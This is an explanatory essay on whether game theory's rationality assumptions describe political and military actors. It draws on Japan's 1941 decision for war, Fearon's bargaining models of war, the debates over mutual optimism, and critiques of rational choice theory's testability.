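# Do game theory's rationality assumptions describe the goals of political and military actors?

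## What game theory assumes about the actors it models

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the subject in a 1944 book, and political scientists have since applied it to arms races, alliances, terrorism and the outbreak of wars. Anyone who uses it has to assume something about what the people in the model want and how they choose. Researchers usually assume that these people are rational, in the narrow technical sense that they have consistent preferences and choose the best means to whatever they prefer. Whether politicians and soldiers are rational in this sense is an old dispute, and much of it is muddled because people can mean different things when they call a decision irrational.

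### One decision and four complaints about it

Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 helps separate the meanings of "rational", because so many people have called it mad. In July, Japanese troops occupied the south of French Indochina. The United States froze Japan's assets, which led to a complete embargo on oil, most of which Japan bought from the United States. To have the embargo lifted, Japan would have had to withdraw from both Indochina and China. Its leaders instead went to war with a country that had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) collects verdicts on the decision, including "a strategic imbecility" from a naval historian and "stark, raving mad" from a congressman the day after Pearl Harbor.

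Calling Japan's leaders irrational could mean that their goals contradicted one another, that their goals were strange, that they held false beliefs, or that they were serving themselves rather than Japan.

There is a case that Japan's goals in 1941 contradicted each other. According to the historian Atsushi Moriyama, in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, Japanese policy papers of the period habitually put opposed positions side by side so that nobody would object. The national policy of 2 July 1941 committed the country to finishing the war in China, advancing south, and, if circumstances allowed, settling matters with the Soviet Union in the north. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, disagrees. He applies the standard test of rationality, a conscious calculation to maximise utility on a consistent set of values, and finds that the Japanese passed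 it after a long and agonised debate between two repugnant alternatives. John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato also count the attack as reasonable because it came out of deliberation, according to Luciani (2023) in *Was Putin's decision to invade Ukraine actually irrational*. Ministers and chiefs of staff did hold 56 meetings on the question between April and December. But a long debate is weak evidence of consistent goals, because a committee can record every member's wishes at each meeting without choosing between them.

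The objection that actors have strange goals is a separate one. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, held that no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking America. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval staff, expected something close to disaster and wanted to fight anyway. "Japan would rather go down fighting than ignobly surrender without a struggle," he told a conference before the Emperor in September. Record concludes that pride and the threat of economic ruin dictated the decision. Preferring a lost war to a humiliating peace may have seemed incredible to Acheson, but it is still a ranking of outcomes.

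The record on beliefs is mixed. Japan's leaders were right that time was against them. They forecast that their fleet would fall from 70 percent of American tonnage in late 1941 to 30 percent by 1944. But they were badly wrong about American will. One rear admiral thought the United States was a nation of immigrants who regarded war as a sport and would lose heart after a severe blow. The leaders also did not look hard for evidence. In the autumn of 1941, the foreign and finance ministers said that there was no reason to enter a war that Japan could not win if it proved long. Moriyama's *The Tojo Cabinet and the political process of 'Reconsideration of National Policy'* shows that the cabinet's policy review then failed to examine a long war.

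It is still unclear whose goals the war served. In *Planning for War*, Smethurst (2020) asks whether the army's elite staff officers wanted the promotions that wars bring, but leaves the answer open. Smethurst does believe the officers knew they could not win. If so, false belief explains much less than it seems to, although Smethurst also describes officers who half believed their own talk about the superior bravery of Japanese troops.

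Each of the four complaints has its own evidence, and one can be true of a government when the others are not. Record is therefore too quick to give up on the word "rationality" and decide that it lies in the eye of the beholder.

### A crisis as a game

A much simplified model of the autumn of 1941 has two players, or decision-makers: the United States and Japan. Each has two strategies. A strategy is a full plan of what a player will do in every situation that could come up. Here each side moves once, without seeing the other's move, so a strategy is a single choice. The United States can press its full demands or offer a compromise, such as the return to the position before July that Japan's ambassador in Washington proposed late in the year. Japan can yield or stand firm. If the United States presses its demands and Japan stands firm, they go to war. If the United States offers a compromise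 and Japan stands firm, Japan gets its trade back and keeps its conquests.

A payoff is a number given to an outcome for one player, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. The payoffs here run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American number first. They are invented, and Japan's are those Acheson might have assigned to it.

| Acheson's Japan | Japan yields | Japan stands firm |
|---|---|---|
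| **US presses** | 4, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **US compromises** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |

The United States gets a higher payoff by pressing, whether Japan yields (4 rather than 3) or stands firm (2 rather than 1). Under pressure, Japan gets 2 from yielding and 1 from war, so it yields. These choices form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Anyone relying on these payoffs would have expected the embargo to work.

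Now swap two of Japan's payoffs, so that a lost war ranks above giving up the empire.

| Nagano's Japan | Japan yields | Japan stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **US presses** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **US compromises** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |

Standing firm is now Japan's better move whatever the Americans do, and the only equilibrium is war. Both sides would prefer the compromise, at 3 each, to the war, at 2 each, but neither can reach it by changing only its own move. Nagano's Japan is as rational as Acheson's, since it has the same options and still picks the one with the higher payoff. An observer who predicted peace from the Acheson table and got war has at least as much reason to doubt the payoffs as to doubt Japan's rationality.

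### The conditions behind the numbers

The numbers in the tables only rank outcomes, which is enough when a player is sure what will follow from each move. When there is risk, the numbers must also measure how much better or worse one outcome is than another. A leader deciding between war and retreat, for example, is comparing a gamble with a certain loss, so it matters how much worse ruin is than retreat. In the 1947 edition of their book, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved when such numbers exist. The version of the proof now in textbooks requires four conditions on an actor's preferences among outcomes and among gambles over outcomes.

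Completeness means that, given any two options, the actor either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A prime minister has incomplete preferences if he cannot say whether losing a province would be worse than losing a tenth of the army, but is not indifferent between them. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, declines to call such a person irrational. But a theory of rational choice cannot then be used to advise the prime minister or predict what he will do.

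Transitivity means that an actor who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z. A president who prefers sanctions to air strikes, air strikes to talks, and talks to sanctions violates this assumption. Whichever option he chooses, he prefers another, a problem that Morris and Ripstein describe in *Practical Reason and Preference*. A rival could exploit these preferences by leading him from one option to the next and getting a concession at each step.

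The continuity assumption rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no odds could offset them. For example, suppose a cabinet prefers keeping an empire to withdrawing from it, and prefers withdrawing to national ruin. At some odds, it must be indifferent between withdrawing for certain and a gamble between keeping the empire and national ruin. People who would not risk a holy place at any odds violate this assumption.

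Independence means that mixing the same third possibility into two options does not change which is better. If a general staff prefers attacking in the south to attacking in the north, it should still do so on learning that there is a one-in-four chance of a storm that would stop either attack with the same result. (Alden (2017), in *Critiques of the rational actor model and foreign policy decision making*, lists a different set of rules: cancellation, transitivity, dominance and invariance. Cancellation does roughly the work of independence.)

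An actor who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. That is, there is a number u for each outcome such that the actor always prefers the gamble with the larger value of

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where each p is the probability of the outcome x beside it. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so nobody can use the numbers to show that Japan wanted its empire more than the United States wanted it gone.

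For example, suppose that the empire has a utility of 1 and ruin a utility of 0, and that the cabinet would be indifferent between withdrawing and fighting a war with a 20 percent chance of success. By the theorem, withdrawal then has a utility of 0.2. If the cabinet puts its chances at 30 percent, war has a utility of 0.3 and it fights; at 10 percent, war has a utility of 0.1 and it withdraws. A prouder cabinet, for which withdrawal has a utility of only 0.05, fights even at 10 percent. An observer therefore cannot tell from a declaration of war alone whether a cabinet overrates its chances or hates retreat, and needs other evidence of what it believed and wanted.

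The theorem is about the pattern of people's choices, so it holds even if nobody does this arithmetic. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given, as they are in roulette. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to people who have to form their own probabilities, as every war cabinet must. How a choice turns out doesn't show whether it was the best one available. Record asks whether Winston Churchill was rational to fight on in 1940, when Britain's only hope was that Germany and Japan would make huge blunders. They did, which Record attributes to sheer luck.

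The four conditions do not mention money or safety. Morris and Ripstein point out that textbook examples with sums of money give the wrong impression, because the interests an actor pursues in the theory are always its own but need not be about itself. A payoff can stand for salvation, revenge or the good name of the dead. The president of Japan's Privy Council, for example, argued for war partly on the grounds that the achievements of the Emperor Meiji, who had died in 1912, would otherwise come to nothing.

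### Thin rationality, thick rationality and Weber

The political scientist John Ferejohn used the term "thin rationality" for having consistent preferences and choosing the best means to satisfy them, whatever the goals are. Thick rationality adds a claim about the goals, usually that actors want wealth, security or power, or want to stay in office. Johnson (1996) discusses examples of each from Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, two critics of the field. Their thin example is Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which holds whatever the voters want, and their thick example is Mancur Olson's work, in which Olson specifies the actors' interests. Most writing on foreign policy also assumes thick rationality. Alden notes that analysts generally define the national interest as more security and more wealth.

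Elster's thin theory is also about consistency, but his "broad" theory asks whether the beliefs and desires are themselves rational, as Mongin (1991) explains in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*. Elster requires that beliefs fit the available evidence and that the actor has gathered a sensible amount of it. He is much less sure what to require of desires. Ferejohn's thick theory adds a guess about what people want, while Elster's broad theory adds a standard for judging what they want and believe. Both of the following examples from 1941 are compatible with thin rationality. Nagano's wish to go down fighting contradicts a thick theory that lists only wealth and security, and the officers' contempt for American stamina, which they hardly checked, fails Elster's broad test.

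The choice between thick and thin theories of rationality depends partly on which risks an analyst will accept. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon concluded from examples in political science that predictions rest mainly on added assumptions, such as what the actors want, and very little on the principle of rationality. If Simon is right, most predictions come from thick theories, which include those assumptions and can therefore turn out plainly false. Thin theories are open to the charge that they are empty, since an analyst can find some goal to fit almost any act. Zafirovski (2005) objects to thick theories on the grounds that rational action requires a link between ends and means, "whatever they may be", and that theorists who include profit or wealth in the definition make every other purpose irrational by definition.

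The sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, distinguished two kinds of rational action. In instrumentally rational action, a person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another. In value-rational action, a person does something out of a conscious belief in its own worth, whether religious, ethical or other, regardless of its prospects of success. An act with a religious goal is not necessarily value-rational, because a thinly rational believer still asks which act would best achieve the goal and drops an act that would not.

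One way to tell the two apart is to change the odds. An admiral who would fight at a 30 percent chance of success but not at 3 percent is acting instrumentally, whatever his cause, while one who would fight with no chance of success is acting for the value's own sake. Nagano is hard to classify. His line about going down fighting sounds like the second admiral, but he also talked of building "an iron wall" of conquests in the Pacific behind which Japan could beat its enemies one by one, which is an instrumental aim. An analyst can always fit an admiral who would fight with no chance of success into a payoff table by counting "having fought" as an outcome he values. The mathematics still works, but the added payoff then provides the whole explanation, which is Simon's point.

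### Knowing that the other side is rational

A player's own rationality is often not enough to settle what it should do, because its best choice can depend on what the other side does. Acheson's Japan does better by yielding if the Americans press and better by standing firm if they compromise, so it has to predict what they will do. If it knows their payoffs and knows that they are rational, it can work out that they will press. In games with more moves, each side must also know that the other knows that it is rational, and so on for more steps. Game theorists meet all these requirements by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which means that all the players are rational, all know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end.

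Common knowledge of rationality is a very strong assumption, yet it does not in general pick out an equilibrium. It only rules out moves that make no sense against a sensible opponent. Suppose that the United States would rather let Japan keep its conquests than fight (swap the American 2 and 1 in the Acheson table). The game then has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice. In one, the Americans press and Japan yields, and in the other, the Americans compromise and Japan stands firm. Common knowledge of rationality does not determine which will happen. It does not even rule out war, because each side may hold out in the expectation that the other will give way.

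A player also cannot infer from the assumption of rationality what the other player wants. If these more cautious Americans know they are facing Nagano's Japan, which stands firm whatever they do, they compromise. If they mistake it for Acheson's Japan, they may well press and get a war, which is their worst outcome. Record gives a similar account of what went wrong in Washington, where officials presumed that the Japanese were realistic and rational and so did not foresee how they would react to the embargo. On Sagan's reading, the officials were right that the Japanese were rational but wrong about their payoffs.

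### The state as one person

Game theory's tables treat a state such as Japan as a unitary actor, as if it were one person with one set of preferences. Elster describes this as assuming that the actor has stable values and beliefs and can carry out its decisions. He finds the assumption strongest in the study of international relations and in the theory of economic planning. It goes well beyond assuming that individuals are rational, because a cabinet of rational ministers may not act rationally as a group.

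In the summer of 1941, as the US Army historian Louis Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, recounts, the foreign minister wanted to attack the Soviet Union, the army wanted to move south, and the prime minister wanted better relations with the United States. Those were their first choices. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the full rankings were these:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
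| **Foreign minister** | North | South | Conciliation |
| **Army** | South | Conciliation | North |
| **Prime minister** | Conciliation | North | South |

In pairwise votes, north beats south, south beats conciliation, and conciliation beats north, each by two to one. Each man's preferences are transitive, but the cabinet's form a cycle. Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking if it also respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and compares two options only by how people rank those two.

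Japan's prime minister could not overrule the army, the navy or the ministries, so, according to Moriyama, the government avoided choosing between them by adopting policies that included what each wanted and postponed the decision. War planning was similar. In August the navy favoured a step-by-step advance that began in the Philippines, and the army favoured one that began in Malaya. They settled on attacking both at once, which neither had preferred. Morton writes that they chose this plan, though it scattered their forces and made timing difficult, because it was the only compromise between them.

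Elster adds that a state has to gather information and carry out decisions through people who may have their own reasons to misreport or disobey. In a payoff table, by contrast, a player always makes the move it has chosen. In September 1931 Japan's army minister sent a major general to Manchuria to stop officers there from blowing up a railway as a pretext for seizing the region. Smethurst writes that the general deliberately arrived too late and spent the night of the explosion with a geisha, and that nobody punished him.

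## Why leaders who count the costs still go to war

A state that acts as one person, with consistent goals and sound beliefs, can still go to war. In the Nagano table, both the United States and Japan preferred the compromise to the war they got. The political scientist James Fearon thinks the main thing a theory of war has to explain is why states fight when both would prefer a settlement. War brings deaths and debts whoever wins, so both sides would be better off if they could agree in advance on roughly what the fighting would have decided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops them.

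Several well-known explanations of war do not show why leaders would choose it despite the losses they expect. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that wars happen because no world government exists to prevent them. That explains why states are free to fight, but not why they choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued that war can be rational when each side expects more from fighting than from leaving things as they are. But the two sides could also stay at peace by agreeing to a new settlement.

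### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute a prize, such as a territory. The whole prize counts as 1, A's share in a settlement is x, and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, each measured as a share of the prize's value to that side. If a is 0.1, A would give up a tenth of the prize to avoid the war. We assume for now that both sides are neutral about risk, so half the prize is worth exactly as much to them as an even chance of all of it.

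A expects p − a from a war, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. B expects 1 − p − b, so it prefers any settlement in which 1 − x is more than that, which is the same as x being less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to war whenever

p − a < x < p + b

These settlements make up the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, so if fighting costs both sides something, there is always a deal that both prefer to war.

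Suppose that A has a 60 percent chance of winning and that war would cost each side 0.1. A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. These add up to 0.8 rather than 1 because the war would destroy 0.2. Both sides would therefore do better than war with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, the range shifts to between 0.8 and 1 but stays just as wide. Military strength therefore affects the terms of a deal but not whether one exists.

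Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. The two sides must understand that there is only one true probability of A winning, even if they estimate it differently. They must be able to divide the prize, or to make up for an indivisible issue with money or concessions on other issues. And neither side can be risk-seeking.

### Goals that leave nothing to bargain over

Fearon mentions one exception in passing: states might enjoy fighting for its own sake. In the model, this makes a cost negative. Suppose B would lose men and money worth 0.1 in a war but values the fighting itself at 0.25, so b is −0.15. B now expects 0.55 from war, its 40 percent chance of the prize plus 0.15. The upper limit of the range falls from 0.7 to 0.45, and since A will not take less than 0.5, the range is empty. War is now worth 1.05 to the two sides together, more than the whole prize, so no division of the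 prize can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

The range closes in this way only if a + b is negative, meaning that B's taste for fighting outweighs both sides' costs combined. If the war would cost A 0.2 rather than 0.1, A would settle for anything above 0.4, and any split that gave it between 0.4 and 0.45 would keep the peace. B's taste for fighting would then get it a bigger share, but would not cause a war.

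A fanatical attachment to the prize narrows the range of acceptable deals but does not eliminate it. Suppose B comes to value the territory ten times as much as before, perhaps because a prophet was born there. The same losses now amount to 0.01 of the prize instead of 0.1, and the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.61. As long as B would accept part of the territory, a deal can exist whether B wants it for religious reasons or for its coal.

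The goals that can rule out a deal concern fighting or settling, such as wanting the enemy to suffer or finding any agreement with him shameful. If shame made any settlement worth 0.25 less to B, the upper limit would again drop to 0.45, as it did when B valued fighting at 0.25. Nagano's Japan hated yielding but still ranked the compromise above war, so its pride alone cannot explain why there was no deal.

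A strong taste for risk can also eliminate the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. A risk-acceptant leader prefers a gamble to a sure outcome equal to the gamble's average result. Suppose B values a share of the prize at the square of its size, so that the whole prize is worth 1 and half is worth only a quarter. War gives B a 40 percent chance of the whole prize at a cost of 0.1, so B values war at 0.3. B needs about 55 percent of the prize to get the same value from a settlement, while A still insists on 50 percent, so they cannot reach a deal even though war is costly to both. A slight taste for risk would not have been enough to prevent one. Fearon compares leaders like B's to compulsive gamblers, who keep accepting bets even though the expected result is the loss of the state. He doubts that there have been many, though he allows that Hitler may have been one. Cautious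 leaders widen the range because they will accept a smaller share to avoid the gamble.

### Private information and the reasons to lie about it

If most leaders dislike both the costs and the risks of war, there is usually a range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. If they fight anyway, it must be because they failed to find such a deal or could not rely on one. One reason they might fail to find one is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not.

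Suppose A makes a single offer to divide what the two sides are disputing, and B can accept it or go to war. B is either weak, in which case A would win a war 60 percent of the time, or strong, in which case A would win 40 percent of the time. Only B knows which. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so a weak B will accept a share of 0.3, but a strong B will accept no less than 0.5. If A offers 0.5, it avoids war and keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when B is weak and gets a war worth 0.3 when B is strong. If A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth 0.6 to it on average, more than the 0.5 it could keep for certain. A rational A therefore makes the low offer and accepts a one-in-four chance of war, even though both sides would prefer some settlements to that war.

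B cannot solve the problem by telling A that it is strong. A weak B would say the same, because A would offer it 0.5 instead of 0.3 if A believed the claim, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon proves that in a model like this, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change, as long as B loses nothing by making the announcement. To be believed, a strong B has to do something that a weak B would be afraid to do, such as mobilising its army or publicly staking its leaders' reputation. A weak B fears such moves largely because they might lead to war, so a rational state may have to risk war to prove that it is not bluffing.

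One of Fearon's cases is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia over Korea and Manchuria. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win and believed that Japan would not dare to attack, so they refused real concessions even though Japan repeatedly offered to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region, and it knew better than any European power how much a decade of reform had improved its largely untested army. If the Russians had known all this, they might have conceded more. But they would have had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about its troops, and Japan could not reveal its plan for winning without making it less likely to work.

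States can hide their resolve as well as their strength. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Germany's foreign secretary had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have made similar threats even if it had not meant to fight.

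### Commitment problems

Two sides that know everything about each other can still go to war because of a commitment problem. This arises when a deal that both prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

Suppose that A and B share a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and that a war this year would give the winner both. A is getting stronger, and its chance of winning a war would rise from 30 percent this year to 90 percent next year. A war costs each side 0.1. If they fight this year, B can expect 1.3, which is 70 percent of the two prizes minus its costs, and A can expect 0.5. Both would do better without a war if B took 0.7 of each year's prize and A took 0.3.

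But B knows that next year A will be able to demand everything, because by then B would expect nothing from a war. Even if A gives B all of this year's prize, B will get only 1 in total, which is less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting now. So B attacks, although A has told no lies and both know the odds. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, and that it need not fear an invasion.

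Sometimes the concession itself changes the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Both sides had far more to lose from a war than from giving up the islands. But the Finns refused, in large part because they expected Stalin to use the new position to press for more. He had just imposed his will on the Baltic states, and he had no way to bind himself not to do the same to Finland. Fearon claims only that this may have caused or contributed to the Winter War. He also suggests that small nations, such as the Finns and the Chechens, may fight wars they expect to lose because they want a reputation for being hard to subdue. Either motive would make such a war instrumental in Weber's sense, so a nation's willingness to fight against terrible odds is not good evidence that it values fighting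 for its own sake.

A third kind of commitment problem comes from the advantage of striking first. Suppose that A would win 75 percent of the time if it attacked first and 45 percent of the time if B did, and that war would cost each side 0.1 of the prize. A will attack if it gets less than 0.65 of the prize, and B will attack if A gets more than 0.55, so no split would keep both from attacking. This happens whenever the gap between A's two chances of winning, here 0.3, exceeds the two sides' combined costs, here 0.2. Fearon doubts that leaders have faced this extreme case, even in 1914. He thinks first-strike advantages more likely raise the risk of war by narrowing the set of deals that would hold, which makes the other problems harder to solve.

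Unusual goals can do the same. When B values the territory ten times as much, a deal still exists, but a + b falls from 0.2 to 0.11. In the example with a weak or strong B, A would gamble on the low offer if the chance of a strong B was under 50 percent. With the smaller a + b, A gambles if that chance is under about 65 percent. Religious or national attachment to a territory can therefore make war more likely even when both sides are rational and a bargain is possible.

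Fearon sets aside two other explanations for war. One is that leaders are irrational and neglect the costs or misjudge the consequences of their actions. The other is that leaders are rational but escape the costs, which fall on soldiers and citizens. He believes both matter in practice, but argues that nobody can tell how much without first working out what rational states would do. He admits that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject.

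### Testing the two mechanisms in the laboratory

It is hard to tell from history whether private information or shifting power matters more, because they often occur together. In 1914, for example, German leaders misjudged whether Britain and Russia would fight, and they also feared Russia's growing army. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, therefore built both mechanisms into laboratory bargaining games, where an experimenter can add or remove each one separately. The games had the same pattern of payoffs as the formal models, but the players could lose only money.

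The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. Private information made no significant difference, but Quek tested its effect only in games where power was shifting. The result therefore suggests that private information adds little to the danger when one side is already rising. It does not show that private information is harmless between states whose relative power is stable, as in the example with the weak or strong B. To see whether the laboratory result was realistic, Quek also studied Japan's decisions before the Pacific War and found that the historical evidence was consistent with the experiment.

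In a later experiment on shifts in power (Abbink, Dong and Huang 2022), high fighting costs almost eliminated wars of this kind, provided the rising side made a large enough offer at the first stage. The same is true in the two-year example. If a war would cost B 0.5 instead of 0.1, B expects only 0.9 from attacking now, so it will stay at peace if A gives up more than nine-tenths of this year's prize. A smaller offer would not be enough, however much the war would cost A.

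These experiments test whether people respond to the incentives as the theory predicts, and on commitment problems they seem to. But an experimenter who pays players in dollars has largely chosen their goals for them, so the results don't show how many real leaders value fighting itself.

### Can two rational sides both expect to win?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In the model, such disagreement can rule out a peaceful settlement. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 60 percent and B puts its own at 70 percent, with costs of 0.1 each. A insists on at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.6, which is more than there is to share. In general, mutual optimism leaves no settlement acceptable to both sides when the sum of their estimates exceeds 1 by more than their combined costs, a + b.

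It is less clear whether rational leaders could hold such beliefs. Fearon relies on the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that two rational people with the same information should assign the same probability to an outcome. On this view, rational leaders can disagree only if they have different information, and when they disagree, each should wonder what the other knows.

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) extends this reasoning with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to bet, the higher number wins 1 from the lower, and each pays a small fee. Suppose both plan to bet only on a high roll, a 4, 5 or 6. Alice's 4 can then at best tie, so she should bet only on a 5 or 6. Bob reasons the same way, so now a 5 can at best tie, and each should bet only on a 6. But then every bet ends in a tie and both lose the fee. So they never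 bet, however high their numbers are.

Fey and Ramsay prove a similar theorem about war. Across all the circumstances in which both sides would choose to fight, their average chances of winning must add up to 1, and so must their average shares in a settlement. Because war also has costs, the two sides cannot both do better by fighting, so at least one of them should see that the other's willingness to fight is bad news. The theorem holds even for leaders who ignore some other kinds of bad news. But it assumes that war happens only if both sides choose it, that either side can get a settlement instead, and that the terms of the settlement do not depend on how the two sides behaved in the crisis.

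Slantchev and Tarar (2009), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, accept the mathematics of Fey and Ramsay's model but reject its assumptions. In one of their examples, each side expects war to be worth a quarter of the prize, but the settlement on offer gives the first side four-fifths and the second one-fifth. The second side would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model it can't, because the first side can prevent war by choosing to negotiate. Slantchev and Tarar remark that, by that logic, the United States could have beaten the insurgents in Iraq by declining to fight them. Unlike someone who turns down a bet and loses nothing, a state that walks away from a crisis may have to give the other side what it wants.

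Slantchev and Tarar use the model with a weak or strong B instead. They call A optimistic if it thinks B is likely enough to be weak that the low offer is worth the risk, and B optimistic if it is strong. War then happens exactly when both are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay object to this kind of model because once B refuses the low offer, A knows that B is strong and would like to offer 0.5, but the rules of the game do not let it. The reply is that if A always made this second offer, a weak B would refuse the first one too, in order to get the second. A would then learn nothing from a refusal and would have no reason to make the second offer.

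This reply shows that differing beliefs can lead two rational states into war. But the optimism in Slantchev and Tarar's model is much weaker than the optimism Blainey described. When A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B is strong, it expects 0.45 from a war, but it could get 0.5 for certain by making the generous offer. A never prefers war to the deal a strong B would accept. It goes to war because it gambled on a better deal and lost. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) also shows that the link between optimism and war does not hold in general. In models where either side can start a war, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other.

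In a 2000 reply to Fearon, the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner objected that experts who have the same facts still disagree about what will happen. War is so complicated that two general staffs could read the same files and honestly reach different odds. Fearon agrees that this happens, but he classes it as bounded rationality, meaning analysts' limited ability to work through a hard problem.

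Kirshner has the stronger argument if rationality means thin rationality. Savage's conditions require each person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but they do not require two people to start from the same ones. Harsanyi's principle adds that requirement. Fearon's own reading of history also supports Kirshner. If leaders disagreed mainly because they had different secret information, a leader facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than he had thought. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggests that bounded rationality may be a more important cause of disagreements about strength than secret information about armies.

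## Whether the rationality assumption can be tested

Fearon could cast doubt on secret information as a source of disagreement because that explanation implied a pattern in past crises, which he looked for and did not find. Critics of rational choice theory, the broader family that includes game theory, complain that its basic assumption can never be tested this way, because when a prediction fails, the theorist can always change something else.

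### The charge of emptiness

The objection assumes that whatever an actor does, an analyst can name a goal that the act serves and so call the act rational. It also assumes that a claim no possible act could contradict explains nothing. If both are true, thin rationality explains nothing.

The premise about goals is true of any single act, since even a cabinet that gives up a province without a shot may value quiet. It is much less plausible for a series of acts. The cabinet in the earlier example assigns a utility of 1 to keeping the empire and 0 to ruin. If it fights when its chance of success is 10 percent, withdrawal must be worth no more than 0.1 to it. If it later faces the same choice with a 30 percent chance of success and withdraws, withdrawal must be worth at least 0.3. No single utility for withdrawal fits both decisions, so a cabinet that had fixed goals and believed those odds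 was not maximising expected utility.

An analyst can still argue that the cabinet was rational by supposing that its goals changed, that it misjudged the odds, or that the later retreat was less humiliating. Any of these might be true, and cabinet minutes or diaries might show it. The theory becomes untestable only if analysts accept such explanations without evidence. Most of them can be ruled out in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the odds and people make their choices minutes apart, yet people still break the theory's rules there. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of gambles in which many people violate the independence condition, and no set of utilities for the prizes fits both of their choices.

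The premise about explanation is right for a claim that stands alone, but researchers seldom use thin rationality alone. Johnson, who defends rational choice theory, calls the thin concept "nearly empty" and says that anyone studying real politics has to add goals, attitudes to risk and information. In the two-year example of a rising power, costlier wars made a preventive attack less likely. That prediction requires players who are consistent and who also want more of the prize and dislike the costs. Abbink and colleagues could then test it by raising the costs. *Rational choice agency and structure* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, points out that theorists mostly discuss this sort of evidence, about how behaviour shifts when the conditions around the players change. Such a test requires the goals to stay fixed while the conditions change, but the analyst does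 not have to know the goals exactly.

The objection therefore shows that thin rationality predicts very little about war without added assumptions about the actors' goals. Once those are added, researchers can only test the rationality and goal assumptions together, so a failed prediction does not reveal which was wrong.

### What to give up when a prediction fails

Donald Green and Ian Shapiro based much of their case on this difficulty in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). They reviewed research on American politics, including voter turnout and the behaviour of legislatures, and found elaborate theory with few successful applications. They complained that when the evidence went against a model, theorists changed the actors' goals, information or taste for risk until the model fitted, or decided that the theory did not apply in that area. Green and Shapiro wanted theorists to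 name a believable rival explanation in advance, and to take credit for beating it only in proportion to how believable it was.

Johnson accepts that testing has lagged behind theory, but he thinks that when a model fails, a researcher should revise the goals it assigns to the actors. He argues that nobody can make sense of other people's actions without assuming that their beliefs and desires are roughly consistent, so the researcher should doubt his own description of the situation before doubting that the actors are rational. Johnson adds that a research tradition can be defeated only by a better one, and that Green and Shapiro do not offer one.

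One of Johnson's examples shows the drawback of this policy. Green and another colleague had studied white Americans' opposition to court-ordered busing, which sent children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to end segregation. Self-interest had little to do with people's opinions on busing but did affect who joined the protests. Johnson sketches a rational explanation for the opinions. Answering a survey takes little effort, a respondent may gain credit with friends by reporting what she said, and she may fear that the government will interfere with her own family next. This is possible, but Johnson thought of it after seeing the results, and if self-interest had shaped opinions too, rational choice theory would have explained that even more easily. His explanation would be more credible if it led to a new prediction that came true, for instance that people oppose busing less when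 nobody they know will hear their answer.

### Walt and the formal study of war

A few years later, Walt (1999) made similar complaints about the study of war in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*. He counted 89 articles with formal models in four leading journals between 1989 and 1998. Of these, 35 contained systematic evidence, and the rest relied on deduction and anecdote. He also considered many of the results trivial, such as the finding that a state will not provoke a crisis if it believes its opponent is much stronger.

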